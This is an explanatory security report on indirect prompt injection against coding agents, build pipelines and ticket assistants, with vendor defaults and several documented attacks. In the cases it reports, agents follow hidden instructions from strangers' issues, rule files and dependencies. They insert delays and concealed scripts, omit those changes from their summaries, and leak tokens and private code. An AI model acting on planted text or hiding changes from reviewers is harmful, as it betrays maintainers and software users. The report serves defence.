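# Injected instructions in coding assistants, build pipelines and ticket systems: how outsiders' text can reach released software

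## How an outsider's text becomes an instruction to a coding assistant

A coding assistant is an AI system that suggests, writes or reviews program code. Current ones run on large language models, programs that take in text and produce a continuation of it. Many can also run commands, edit files and post comments, and an assistant that can take such actions is called an agent. Coding assistants read a lot of text, some of it written by strangers in bug reports, proposed changes, the comments of borrowed code and support tickets. An injected instruction is text that someone plants in such material so that the assistant will treat it as an order. Researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection. Its effects can spread beyond the developer's own machine because agents that read strangers' bug reports may run in the same automation that builds and publishes the software, where a bad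 change can reach everyone who installs the next version.

### Where strangers' text enters

GitHub is a website where software projects keep their code in repositories, which hold a project's files and their history. Nakibly and Babo (2026) argue in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that GitHub is probably where the largest number of privileged agents read the largest volume of untrusted text.

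An issue is a post on a project's page, usually reporting a bug or requesting a change. On a public project, anyone with an account can file one. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into the project's code. An outsider may open one, but a maintainer, someone with authority over the project, decides whether to merge it. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a pull request as a place to discuss and review work before it becomes part of the project.

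Projects use a continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipeline to test, build and publish their software automatically. On GitHub, a pipeline consists of workflows, which are files in the repository that list what to run and which event starts it, such as a new pull request, a new issue or a set time of day. GitHub gives the automatic labelling of new issues as a standard example, so the idea of a workflow that any stranger can start is older than the AI agents that now do the labelling. Workflows run on machines called runners, and GitHub's own service provides a new virtual machine for each run.

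A secret is a sensitive value that a project stores for its workflows, such as the password for publishing a package. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file explicitly includes it. An access token is a string of characters used in place of a login, and anyone who holds it can do what it permits. GitHub automatically creates a token for each job in a workflow and limits it to the workflow's repository. The token expires when the job finishes, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners.

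The oldest AI system in this setting is code completion, which proposes the next line or function while a developer types. The developer sees only the suggestion, but the tool typically sends the model snippets from recently opened files and related parts of the code, as well as the line being typed. When asked to fix a bug, an agent in an editor reads the issue, opens files, runs commands and edits the code, usually with the developer present.

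Agents in a pipeline often run unattended. A triage agent labels and sorts new issues or spots duplicates. A review agent comments on pull requests and may approve them. Others run in a workflow with access to a shell, the program that executes typed commands, and to any tokens and secrets the workflow holds. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, searched GitHub's code in September 2026 for the ready-made components that put a vendor's agent into a pipeline. They found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. These counts include files whether or not a stranger can trigger the agent, so the number of exposed projects may be much smaller.

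The last system, the ticket system, is separate from the code. Companies use ticket systems such as Atlassian's Jira to track requests, and some accept tickets from customers or the public. An employee can connect an assistant to the ticket system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link assistants to outside tools and data. When the employee asks for a summary of the open tickets, the assistant reads whatever the customers wrote, with the employee's access rights.

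### One stream of tokens

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text a few characters long. For a triage agent, the sequence might start with the vendor's general instructions, continue with the maintainers' instruction to choose a label, and end with the text of the issue. Vendors can put markers between these parts and train models to respect them, but Nakibly and Babo write that a model has no reliable mechanism for telling instructions from data. People find a model useful because it follows instructions in ordinary language, so it may also follow an instruction that an outsider has written in the issue.

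Simon Willison, a software developer, coined "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that exploits the same problem. In SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's input into a database query, and if the visitor types the right punctuation, the database executes part of that input as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately. With language models, Willison (2025) wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, "everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", and he knew of no fully reliable way to prevent the consequences. He also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into saying something its vendor forbids. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the vendor, when it puts their own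 users' data at risk.

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves text where an application is likely to fetch it. The paper compares processing such text to running arbitrary code from a stranger. It also reports that in early 2023 the filter on Microsoft's Bing Chat covered what users typed but not what the system retrieved. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak prompt, but followed the same kind of prompt when it arrived in retrieved material.

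Greshake and colleagues had a weaker result for coding assistants. They planted an instruction in a comment inside a software package and opened the package in an editor with GitHub Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's Codex model. The comment could steer Copilot's suggestions as long as Copilot included it in the snippets it sent to the model. But the effect depended heavily on context and was much weaker when the comment was part of a larger application. The researchers did not know how Copilot chose its snippets, because the method was proprietary, and they left open whether the attack was practical. They also conceded that anyone who gets a developer to import a package can already run code on that developer's machine. A malicious comment is harder to detect than malicious code, however, because automated tests execute code and skip comments, so only a person reading the source would find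 it.

Whether a planted text works depends partly on chance. The same model may follow it on one run and not on the next, and attackers can reword it as many times as they like. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, usually the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

### Hidden text

An injected instruction can be in plain view, as in a code comment, but on GitHub an attacker can easily hide it from human readers. People write issues and pull requests in Markdown, a simple notation that GitHub converts into a formatted page. Text inside an HTML comment, between the markers `<!--` and `-->`, stays in the source but doesn't appear on the page. GitHub's *Basic writing and formatting syntax* lists this as an ordinary feature. Projects often use it, for example to tell newcomers what to write in the forms they fill in.

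Most agents receive the raw Markdown, so a maintainer who opens an issue on the website may see only a short bug report while their agent also gets a paragraph of instructions. Checking the issue by eye before handing it to an agent gives little protection in that case, because the maintainer doesn't see those instructions.

Nakibly and Babo list other ways to hide text. Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters, includes invisible ones that a writer can use to spell out a whole message. A writer can also set a formula in the same colour as the page, or use style commands to shrink or hide a passage. GitHub strips these commands, but package registries and editor previews that display the same file may apply them.

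The risk also depends on who writes a text and whose agent reads it. A project's maintainers write its README, the introductory page, and visitors' assistants read it, so an attack there needs a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users. Anyone can write an issue, however, and the maintainers' own agents read it with the maintainers' permissions. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy because it has authority that the attacker lacks and can be made to use it on the attacker's behalf.

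### Part of the task, or standing orders

Not all the text in the stream arrives with the same standing. Isbarov and colleagues distinguish two levels of trust.

The workflow copies the body of an issue or pull request into the prompt as part of the task. The model receives this text with the authority of a user's message, though recent models increasingly decline to follow instructions they find there. An instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, has more authority. It contains the project's lasting rules for agents, such as how to run the tests, which conventions to follow and which folders to leave alone. The agent loads the file at the start and treats its contents as coming from the operator, the party that set the agent up.

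An outsider can give an agent an instruction file through a pull request, even if no maintainer merges it. In an automated review, the workflow fetches the code under review onto the runner before the agent starts, including any files the outsider added or altered. If one of them is an instruction file in the usual place, the agent's software loads it before the review begins. The agent then reviews the outsider's contribution with the outsider's instructions already loaded. An issue cannot do this by itself, since it is only text and adds no file to the repository.

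The model can decline an order in a pull request's description, but instruction files are loaded by the harness, the conventional software that assembles the model's input and executes its commands. Isbarov and colleagues argue that once the harness has loaded an outsider's file as the project's own, the model cannot distinguish it from a file the owner wrote. Training a model to be warier of issue text still leaves instruction files open to this attack. How much an agent's behaviour changes when text is loaded as project instructions, rather than read in an issue or pull request, has to be determined by experiment.

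All this assumes that the agent starts without anyone's approval. Some projects require a maintainer to approve each workflow run that an outsider triggers. If the maintainer withholds approval, the attack fails because the agent never runs, but approving the run leaves the project exposed.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for judging whether an injected instruction could make an agent steal data. An agent is at risk when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate with the outside. The last is easy to overlook because ordinary features can provide it. An agent that can request a web page can put stolen data in the address it requests, and one that can display a link can put the data in the link's address, so that the user sends it out by clicking.

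A triage agent may meet all these conditions without anyone planning it. The job's token and any secrets on the runner are private data, the issue is untrusted content, and a public comment can carry data out. Willison (2025) applied the same test to Atlassian's MCP server, which links assistants to Jira, after the security firm Cato had demonstrated an attack through a support ticket. A single connection could read internal data, take in tickets from outsiders and post replies that those outsiders could see. He doubted that Atlassian could fix the combination itself and recommended that a person confirm any reply before it goes to a possible attacker. In earlier cases, too, vendors had mostly blocked the route by which data left, and the model remained as likely to follow planted text as before.

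The rule covers little besides data theft. Isbarov and colleagues call the trifecta the precondition for prompt injection attacks, which is broader than Willison's claim. It also doesn't fit their own experiments, because in some of them the attacker only wants a review agent to overlook a flaw, and no data needs to leave. An agent with nothing to steal can still mislabel an issue, approve a bad change or write one.

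### Four steps to a release

For planted text to harm the users of a piece of software, four things have to happen in order:

1. An assistant reads the text.
2. The assistant acts on it.
3. Someone, or some automatic rule, merges the result into the project, or the action gives the attacker credentials that can publish.
4. A release carries the result to users.

In an invented, harmless example, a stranger uses a free calendar program whose reminders arrive an hour late, and wants the maintainers to deal with this first. The stranger files an issue describing the fault and adds an HTML comment asking the agent that sorts the issue to label it "urgent".

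The new issue starts a workflow on a runner. The workflow passes the issue's raw text to a triage agent, along with the maintainers' instruction to choose a label based on how serious the fault is. That is the first step, and the maintainers see only the complaint about reminders on the project's page. The model may well ignore the hidden request and choose "minor". If it complies, the agent uses the job's token to attach the label "urgent", which completes the second step. The stranger gets what they wanted, and their issue moves ahead of someone else's in the queue.

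No release changes as a result. A label is not code, so there is nothing to merge, and the agent never disclosed its token, which expires when the job ends.

Small changes to the set-up would carry the text further. For example, the label "urgent" could start a second workflow in which a coding agent drafts a fix. By default, GitHub would not start that workflow when the triage agent adds the label, because actions taken with a job's automatic token do not trigger new runs, except for two event types meant for starting workflows deliberately. The rule applies only to that token, so a project that gives its triage agent a more powerful one loses the protection. If the coding agent did run, its draft would still have to pass review by a person or by another agent that outsiders' text can also reach.

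Stealing credentials is a shorter route. If the triage agent could run commands and its runner held a secret for publishing packages, an attacker could use the hidden comment to request the secret instead of a label. An attacker who obtained it could publish a version of the program directly, without a pull request for anyone to review. Credential theft of this sort led to the unauthorised release of the coding assistant Cline in February 2026.

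### Script injection without a model

An older attack also arrives through text that outsiders submit and is easy to mistake for this one. Some workflows insert the title of an issue or pull request into a shell command, for instance to check that it begins with the right word. GitHub's *Script injections* explains that the system substitutes the title into the script before the shell runs it. A title containing a quotation mark can therefore end the quoted string early, and the shell runs the rest as a command. Branch names and email addresses can be used the same way.

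Script injection doesn't involve a language model. The shell interprets punctuation by fixed rules, so the attack always works on a vulnerable workflow. The workflow's author can prevent it entirely by keeping outsiders' text out of any place where a program would interpret it as code. An injected instruction needs no special punctuation, but it works only if a model follows it, which happens some of the time, and no comparable edit to the workflow makes the model immune. Nakibly and Babo therefore left script injection out of their count of attacks on agents.

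Script injection and prompt injection can occur in the same incident. An injected instruction may lead an agent to run a shell command, and a carelessly written workflow may paste an agent's answer into a script just as it would paste a title. The two differ in where the outsider's text first becomes an instruction, which is the shell in script injection and the model in prompt injection.

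## What the products read and trust by default, according to their documentation

The makers' documentation only partly supports the claim that coding agents trust strangers' text by default, and much depends on what "default" means. A product default is what the agent does when a project installs it and changes nothing. An example workflow is a file that the maker publishes for projects to copy, and it can override the product's defaults. A customer's choice is a setting that the project's maintainers change themselves.

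By default, Anthropic's Claude Code Action runs only for users with write access, which is permission to change the project's code. But Anthropic also publishes an example workflow for sorting new issues, which Isbarov and colleagues list as allowing any user to start the agent. A maintainer who copies that workflow turns off the action's main protection, perhaps without noticing.

### Who can start the agent

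If a workflow using Claude Code Action contains no prompt, the agent waits until someone writes "@claude" in a comment or a new issue. If it contains a prompt, the agent runs on whatever event the workflow specifies. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, in both modes the action checks that the user who triggered an issue or pull request event has write access. It also rejects bots unless the maintainers have listed them.

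Maintainers can lift the write-access check with the `allowed_non_write_users` setting. Anthropic's *Security*, the action's security page, marks this setting "RISKY" and recommends it only for workflows with very few permissions, such as one that can only label issues. Allowing all bots can have a similar effect on a public project, because the action doesn't check whether a permitted bot has write access. Anyone could then create a GitHub app, have it file an issue, and so start the agent with their own prompt.

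Similarly, only users with write access can run the Codex Action unless the maintainers name others, according to OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*. OpenAI warns that if the maintainers open it to everyone, strangers may use the project's API key to run Codex for free. A sudden run of issues about mining Bitcoin on a project unrelated to cryptocurrency would be a sign of this.

GitHub also requires write access to start Copilot's cloud agent (also called the coding agent). Projects can set up "automations" that start this agent on a schedule or in response to an event. By default, automations ignore events from users without write access, but maintainers can choose to include those events.

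Google leaves more to the author of the workflow. Its *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* advises preferring reviews that a maintainer starts deliberately, and advises against running reviews on forks, the separate copies of a project in which outsiders prepare their changes. The makers of Cline, another coding assistant, publish an example workflow that does not check who starts the agent. Isbarov and colleagues found that it runs whenever anyone writes "@cline" in a comment on an issue.

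On public projects, GitHub also withholds secrets from runs triggered by a fork's pull request. The API key that an agent needs to reach its model is usually one of those secrets, so Anthropic notes that its example review workflow runs only on pull requests from branches inside the project. A maintainer who wants automatic reviews of outsiders' work can use a different trigger, `pull_request_target`, which makes the secrets available. Isbarov and colleagues made this change to Google's example before they tested it. Google documents the option with a security warning, and a project is exposed in this way only if its maintainer chooses that trigger.

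### What text reaches the model

Checking who starts the agent doesn't restrict whose text it reads. When a maintainer writes "@claude" under a stranger's bug report, the maintainer passes the write-access check and Claude reads the stranger's report. Scheduled runs skip this check because no user triggers them. In one of Anthropic's examples, a scheduled run summarises a project's open issues every morning, and on a public project anyone could have written those issues.

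Agents generally receive raw Markdown, but Anthropic's action first removes HTML comments, invisible characters, the alternative text of images and some other places where text can be hidden. It does not remove visible instructions. Anthropic warns that "new bypass techniques may emerge" and recommends that maintainers read the raw text of outside contributions before Claude processes them. Maintainers can also list the users whose comments Claude may see.

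Copilot's cloud agent has a stricter rule for comments. GitHub states that the agent never receives HTML comments or comments from users without write access. However, according to GitHub's *Application card*, the task in an issue becomes part of the prompt, so a maintainer who assigns a stranger's issue to Copilot also passes on the stranger's visible text. The same document lists the pull request's title, body and changed code as part of the prompt for Copilot code review, a separate feature that comments on pull requests. The cloud agent can also take in context from Jira, Slack and other outside services if a team connects them.

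With the Codex Action, the customer supplies the prompt, so the documentation's examples matter more. An early version of OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, from October 2025, had an example that pasted each pull request's title and body directly below the reviewer's instructions. The May 2026 example reads the instructions from a file in the repository instead. This keeps the pull request's description out of the initial prompt, but Codex still reads the proposed code. The workflow also fetches the proposed version of the project before it opens the instruction file, so a pull request that edited this file would apparently change the reviewer's instructions too. The write-access check should stop an outsider from exploiting this, as long as nobody has relaxed it.

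OpenAI asks customers to clean up text from pull requests, commit messages and issues, and to check it for hidden text, before passing it to Codex. Anthropic and GitHub build at least part of that work into their products.

### Permissions before anyone changes a setting

To install Claude's GitHub app, a project must grant it read and write access to code, issues and pull requests, as well as workflows and several other things. GitHub doesn't let the project accept only some of these permissions. Claude Code Action relies on only three of them, and Anthropic explains how to create an app with fewer permissions. The token the action receives is short-lived and works only on the repository where the action runs.

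The agent's tools determine what it can do with this access. If a workflow gives Claude a plain-text prompt, Claude has no shell or GitHub API access until the maintainers grant them. When Claude answers a mention, it puts its changes on a new branch and posts a link, and a person has to open the pull request. However, Isbarov and colleagues record tool access in Anthropic's issue-sorting example as unrestricted. That example therefore lets anyone start an agent that has a wide choice of tools, although Anthropic's security page recommends keeping both tools and permissions to the minimum when outsiders can start the agent.

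OpenAI states that Codex "has broad access on GitHub-hosted runners unless you restrict it". By default, the Codex action removes administrator rights from the account that Codex uses, mainly so that Codex can't read the API key from the machine's memory. OpenAI's *codex action* page still listed this default in September 2026. Codex can edit files in its working folder, but its standard sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, has no network access. In OpenAI's October 2025 example, Codex ran in a job that could only read the code, and a separate job posted its review. By May 2026, the example also gave the job that runs Codex permission to write to pull requests.

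Copilot's cloud agent has the tightest limits of the four on what it can do to a project. It can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge a pull request. The person who asked for the work can't approve it either, and by default workflows don't run on the result until someone with write access clicks a button. A firewall limits which internet addresses the agent can reach. Most of these limits apply after the agent has acted, so they make it harder for a planted instruction to get from the second of the four steps to the third.

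GitHub's bug bounty programme similarly asks for reports that show the coding agent reaching something outside its assigned repository. An injected instruction that only spoils the agent's work inside that repository may not qualify, and a human reviewer would have to catch it.

Google recommends giving the Gemini CLI Action a short list of tools for listing, reading and searching files, and a token with minimal permissions. The Google example that Isbarov and colleagues tested allowed five shell commands, all ordinary ones for printing or searching text. These commands can't change a project's code by themselves, but some can read files that hold credentials.

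One of those files comes from GitHub rather than an AI vendor. Most workflows begin with GitHub's standard component for copying a project onto the runner, which by default leaves the job's token in the copied folder. Google's example workflow turns this off, but the examples from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cline leave it on, so the agent works in a folder that already contains the token.

### Whose instruction file the agent loads

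All four products load instruction files. Anthropic tells projects to put their standards in CLAUDE.md, which Claude reads on every run. Isbarov and colleagues report that Codex looks through the project's folders for AGENTS.md, and that Gemini loads GEMINI.md as trusted memory. Copilot takes its instructions from `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, according to *GitHub Copilot Custom Instructions and Risks*, a 2025 post on the security blog Embrace The Red. For security, it matters whether the agent loads the maintainers' version of the file or the one in an outsider's pull request.

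Before version 1.0.74, Anthropic's Claude Code Action read a file called `.mcp.json` from the branch under review and connected to every MCP server listed there. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, an attacker could use such a file to run code on the runner and steal the workflow's secrets. The attack worked only if someone with sufficient access, or an automatic trigger, started Claude on the pull request. Since version 1.0.74, the action replaces that file and the project's `.claude` folder with the versions from the branch the pull request would merge into.

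By late April 2026 the list of files to replace also included the CLAUDE.md in the project's top folder. An outside contributor, mahangu (2026), pointed out in the proposed change *fix: restoreConfigFromBase covers nested CLAUDE.md* that the list missed CLAUDE.md files in subfolders. Anthropic also offers a simpler component for building custom workflows, which lacks this protection and doesn't check who started the run. Isbarov and colleagues report that Claude Code Action loaded a CLAUDE.md from an unmerged pull request. This is hard to reconcile with the list unless they tested a version that didn't yet replace the top-level file.

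Google took a different approach with version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI, the program that its action runs. Customers who run the program unattended now have to decide whether to trust the folder it works in. If all the input comes from trusted people, customers set a variable that marks the folder as trusted. If strangers can contribute, Google tells customers to restrict the workflow first and then set the same variable. The variable therefore records a customer's decision to trust the folder, but not whether they restricted the workflow. Google's advisory, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208*, covers every workflow that uses the action. Most of these workflows should have received the new version automatically, because the action runs the latest release unless a project has specified an older one.

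Some projects add their own precautions. The software project Flutter has a prompt file, *gemini invoke*, in which its maintainers tell Gemini to post a plan and wait for one of them to approve it. They also tell it to put markers around any text it reads from files and to treat that text as untrusted, though the markers help only if Gemini follows that instruction.

### Where "by default" is accurate

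The table compares the documented defaults of the four products. The dates are those of the documentation, since the makers revise it often.

| | Claude Code Action | Codex Action | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation as of | 10 June 2026 (security); autumn 2026 (set-up) | 26 May 2026 | 28 April 2026 | 3 June and 28 July 2026 |
| Who can start it | Users with write access | Users with write access | Depends on the workflow | Users with write access |
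| Outsiders' text it may read | Issues, pull requests and comments, minus known kinds of hidden text | Whatever the prompt includes, and the proposed code | Whatever the workflow supplies | Visible text of an assigned issue, but not outsiders' comments |
| Initial access | Write access to code, but no shell for plain-text prompts | Can edit its working folder; no administrator rights or network | Depends on the workflow | Can push to one branch; limited internet; can't merge |
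| Instruction file | CLAUDE.md | AGENTS.md | GEMINI.md | copilot-instructions.md |
| Maker's advice or warning | Read outsiders' raw text first | Clean inputs and check for hidden text | Restrict tools and token permissions | Issues and comments can hide instructions |
| "Trusts outsiders by default" | Overstated for the product, accurate for the issue-sorting example | Overstated | The customer has to decide | Overstated |

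The phrase is wrong about who can start Claude Code Action, the Codex Action and Copilot's cloud agent. It would be fair to make the narrower claim that, once an authorised person or a schedule has started a run, these agents may read outsiders' text, and the documentation doesn't guarantee that they will treat it only as data. The phrase fits Cline's published example and Anthropic's issue-sorting example much better, because strangers can start both. It may also have fitted Gemini CLI before version 0.39.1, when unattended runs lacked the new controls.

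The defaults of Cursor, Atlassian's Rovo and ServiceNow's Now Assist remain an open question in this report because the evidence on them comes from outside researchers, not the makers' documentation. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, so the developer is normally present and starts the agent. Isbarov and colleagues cite earlier work on instructions hidden in its rules files, which Cursor reads as project policy. Developers who use such an editor don't necessarily choose everything that goes into the prompt. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that a comparable product, Microsoft's VS Code with Copilot, automatically adds relevant files from the open project to the developer's question.

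Atlassian's MCP server can give an assistant access to customers' tickets, as Willison's example showed, but only after an employee connects the assistant to the server. Researchers have attacked Now Assist through a setting that lets its agents discover one another. Neither case shows how the product behaves with its default settings.

### From defaults to exposed projects

Claude Code Action's defaults affect far more projects than its rivals' defaults do. It accounts for almost nine in ten of the workflow files that Isbarov and colleagues counted for the three vendors' actions in September 2026. The count doesn't measure how many projects use Copilot's cloud agent, which doesn't need such a file.

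Under the documented defaults, the run fails when a stranger mentions "@claude". An attack can succeed only if the maintainers have let outsiders start the agent, or if an authorised run reads text that an outsider wrote. The agent must also have tools or permissions useful to an attacker. Counting file names can't show how many projects meet these conditions.

Products don't always behave as their documentation says, and attackers look for cases where they don't. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that Claude Code Action could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted content from GitHub. CodeAnt AI, a security vendor, found a more specific failure in version 1.0.185. The action is supposed to ignore anything added to a discussion after an authorised user has started a run. But it could mistake someone else's later event of the same name for the one that had started the run,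 and so let the newer text through. In CodeAnt's example, the attacker was a collaborator who could comment and manage labels but couldn't change code. The write-access check correctly refused this person's own attempt to start Claude, but their text still reached a run that a maintainer had authorised.

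## Demonstrations with poisoned comments, files and issues on developers' assistants

Security researchers plant text and record what a product does with it to find where its behaviour differs from its documentation. In the cases below, a developer is using the assistant in an editor, a cloud workspace or a chat about a repository. The researchers usually played both the attacker and the developer. Some of the attacks changed a program's code, while others stole data or ran the attacker's commands.

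### Planted text that changes code

In July 2025 NVIDIA's security researchers reported to OpenAI that a malicious dependency could redirect its coding agent, Codex. A dependency is a package of borrowed code that a program needs to run. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the researchers wrote a tiny program that prints "Hello, World!" and a library for it to depend on. The developer asked Codex to change the greeting, and Codex worked in an isolated environment without internet access. When the library ran during the build, it checked for a setting that marks Codex's environment and then wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project. On an ordinary developer's machine, the library would have left the project unchanged.

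The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay at the start of the program and to keep the delay out of every summary. Codex added the delay, along with a code comment with an instruction for AI summarisers not to mention it, and the pull request summary omitted it. The file also contained an instruction to ignore the developer's own request. The modified program that NVIDIA published still has the old greeting, so a developer who ran it would have noticed that something was wrong, but only after the five-minute delay.

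OpenAI replied in August 2025 that the attack doesn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and that it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, and for this test it mostly is. The library could already run code, as Greshake and colleagues had conceded about malicious packages in general, so it could have edited the program's files itself. It also runs inside the finished program, where it could cause a delay without the agent. The agent adds a change to the project's own source code, which would remain after the maintainers removed the library, and a misleading description for whoever reviews that change.

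OpenAI's argument assumes that the attacker can already run code, but an AGENTS.md file can reach a project without that. Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, reported that the command-line version of Codex, running unattended, carried out instructions in a project's AGENTS.md before acting on the user's request. An attacker who can commit one line to a public repository doesn't need a malicious dependency. On 7 August 2025, Check Point Research told OpenAI about a similar flaw, in which a project's files could make the command-line program run an attacker's commands. OpenAI released a fix on 20 August, the day after it turned down NVIDIA's report.

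Developers sometimes install the planted file themselves. Cursor and GitHub Copilot both read rule files, which contain instructions for the assistant and which developers often copy from public collections. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, described an attack that his firm, Pillar Security, named the "Rules File Backdoor". The researchers used invisible Unicode characters to hide instructions in a harmless-looking rule file. When asked for a simple web page, Cursor produced one that loads a script from the attacker's site, and didn't mention the script in its reply. Copilot did the same. According to SC Media, the hidden text presented the script as a security measure required by company policy.

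The attack works only if someone adds the rule file to the project, so an outsider who proposes it must get it merged before the assistant reads it. But in March 2025, GitHub's page for approving pull requests didn't show the hidden characters. Once the file is in place, it affects everyone on the team who uses the assistant. The script is visible in the new page's code, so a developer who read that code would find it.

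Cursor told Pillar that users were responsible for the risk, and didn't change its position after Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration. GitHub also said that users are responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May, however, GitHub (2025) introduced a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text, and referred readers to Pillar's research. The warning helps people who view the file on GitHub's website, but it doesn't remove the text that the assistant reads.

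Outsiders who can't add files to a project can often still open an issue. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) describes how the security firm tested this route in August 2025 on a small web application of its own. The issue asked for Spanish and French translations, and the researchers, acting as the maintainers, assigned it to Copilot's coding agent. GitHub removed HTML comments before the agent read an issue, so the researchers hid their text in an HTML tag meant for pictures. The text imitated an earlier conversation in which the user asked the assistant to run a "security" script in secret and the assistant agreed.

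Copilot downloaded and ran the script, then opened a pull request that looked like ordinary translation work. The script had altered the project's lock file, an automatically generated list of each dependency's exact version and download address. One address now led to a copy of a legitimate package with a backdoor that let an attacker run commands on the server. Trail of Bits chose the lock file because programmers rarely review it. The researchers then ran the altered application and used the backdoor to read a system file.

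Copilot's firewall didn't prevent the download because its default list of permitted addresses includes the one GitHub uses to serve files from public repositories, and anyone can put a file there. Trail of Bits reports no response from GitHub. If a project requires approvals, the person who assigned the work can't approve the result, so a second person would also have to overlook the altered address.

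*Copilot or Coconspirator*, by a security researcher who writes as adnanthekhan, describes an attack that needed no merge. The attacker files a reasonable issue and waits for the maintainer to assign it to Copilot. The attacker then edits the issue before Copilot reads it, and restores the original wording afterwards. A maintainer who checked the raw text before assigning the issue would have found nothing wrong with it. The researcher reported the attack to GitHub on 21 May 2025, two days after the coding agent entered public preview.

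In the test, the edited issue asked for a document about humane software practices, and the URL of a link in the issue contained a request for a new workflow. Copilot committed the workflow to its own branch. GitHub required a maintainer's approval for runs that Copilot triggered, but someone else could trigger this workflow without approval by opening a pull request against Copilot's branch. That run gave the attacker every secret available to the repository and a token with full write access.

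GitHub blocked that trigger within two days, corrected the timing flaw in July and paid the researcher a bounty. François Proulx of Boost Security independently found the same flaw a few days after the first report. Copilot would still commit a malicious workflow if an issue asked for one, according to adnanthekhan, but an outsider could no longer start it directly. GitHub doesn't consider prompt injection alone a vulnerability, which may explain why it fixed the surrounding steps. A second report by the same researcher, whose details are still undisclosed, described a problem that was present when the researcher retested it in December 2025.

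### Planted text that steals data or runs commands

GitHub Codespaces provides a cloud workspace with an editor and Copilot built in. When a developer opened a codespace from an issue, Copilot automatically received the issue's description as a prompt. Orca Security used this in an attack it named RoguePilot. Its researchers showed that instructions could be hidden in an HTML comment in the issue, a method that GitHub had already blocked for the coding agent.

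Copilot was supposed to read and write files only inside the project's folder. The researchers had prepared a pull request containing a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, in this case the one where Codespaces keeps the workspace's access token. Following the planted instructions, Copilot fetched the pull request and opened the link, which gave it the token. It then created a data file that named a web address where the editor could look up the file's format, and included the token in that address. The editor contacted the address automatically, which sent the token to the researchers' server.

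Anyone with the token could read and change the repository. The Hacker News reported in February 2026 that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had patched the flaw. Orca doesn't say which part of the chain changed. The automatic lookup was a known weakness. One of Orca's researchers had earlier helped find a flaw in Cursor that used it, and Cursor had responded by turning the feature off by default.

Chat assistants are attractive targets for data theft because they can read whatever the person asking is allowed to read. In 2025 the security firm Legit Security attacked two of them. *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* describes the attack on Duo, GitLab's assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Claude. Legit hid instructions in source code, commit messages, and the descriptions and comments of issues and merge requests (GitLab's term for pull requests). Duo responded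 to the instructions in all these places.

In the main test, a user asked Duo an ordinary question about a file in a public project. Instructions hidden in the file led Duo to fetch code from one of the user's private projects, encode it, and add it to the address of an image in its answer. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it sent the code to Legit's server.

Legit informed GitLab in February 2025 and published its account in May. GitLab told the firm that it had fixed both Duo's vulnerability to planted instructions and its display of unsafe content. But the patch Legit describes only stops Duo from displaying images and forms that point to addresses outside GitLab. Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* concluded that the risk remained after the fix. Hidden text could also make Duo describe a malicious merge request as safe, which blocking images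 wouldn't prevent.

GitHub already restricted images in this way when a researcher at the same firm attacked its Copilot Chat in June 2025. GitHub's pages load images only from GitHub's own addresses. Outside images pass through a relay named Camo, and GitHub signs each relay address in advance, so a model can't make up a working address that contains stolen text. In Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, the researcher first obtained a signed address for each letter and symbol and listed them in a hidden comment on a pull request. When another user asked Copilot Chat to explain the pull request, it spelled out private text as a series of invisible images. The researcher could read the text from the order in which the relay requested the images.

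The researcher obtained the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private issue. Copilot also searched the user's code for a cloud service's access keys and leaked the result. By 14 August 2025, GitHub had fixed the vulnerability by turning off all images in Copilot Chat. As in the earlier cases that Willison described, the fixes for Duo and Copilot Chat blocked the route through which data leaked. Both assistants had also followed hidden instructions to recommend a malicious package, and a developer who took that advice could bring harmful code into a project.

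*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes an attack that starts with a repository belonging to the attacker. Hall and Engelbrecht work for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for investigating flaws in AI systems. In their test, a developer downloaded the project and asked Claude Code to get it running. Claude Code followed the setup notes, hit an error and ran the command suggested in the error message. The command started a script that fetched a line of text from the attacker's record in the domain name system, the internet's address directory, and executed it. The line opened a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker could type commands on the developer's machine under the developer's account.

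This is a borderline case of an injected instruction. The setup notes look ordinary, and a person who followed them would have run the same command with the same result. The agent matters mainly because it may run the script when nobody has read it. Hall and Engelbrecht write that the repository contained no malicious code and that no human reviewer would see the harmful command. But the repository does contain the script that fetches a stranger's text and runs it, and a careful reviewer could object to that without knowing what the text was.

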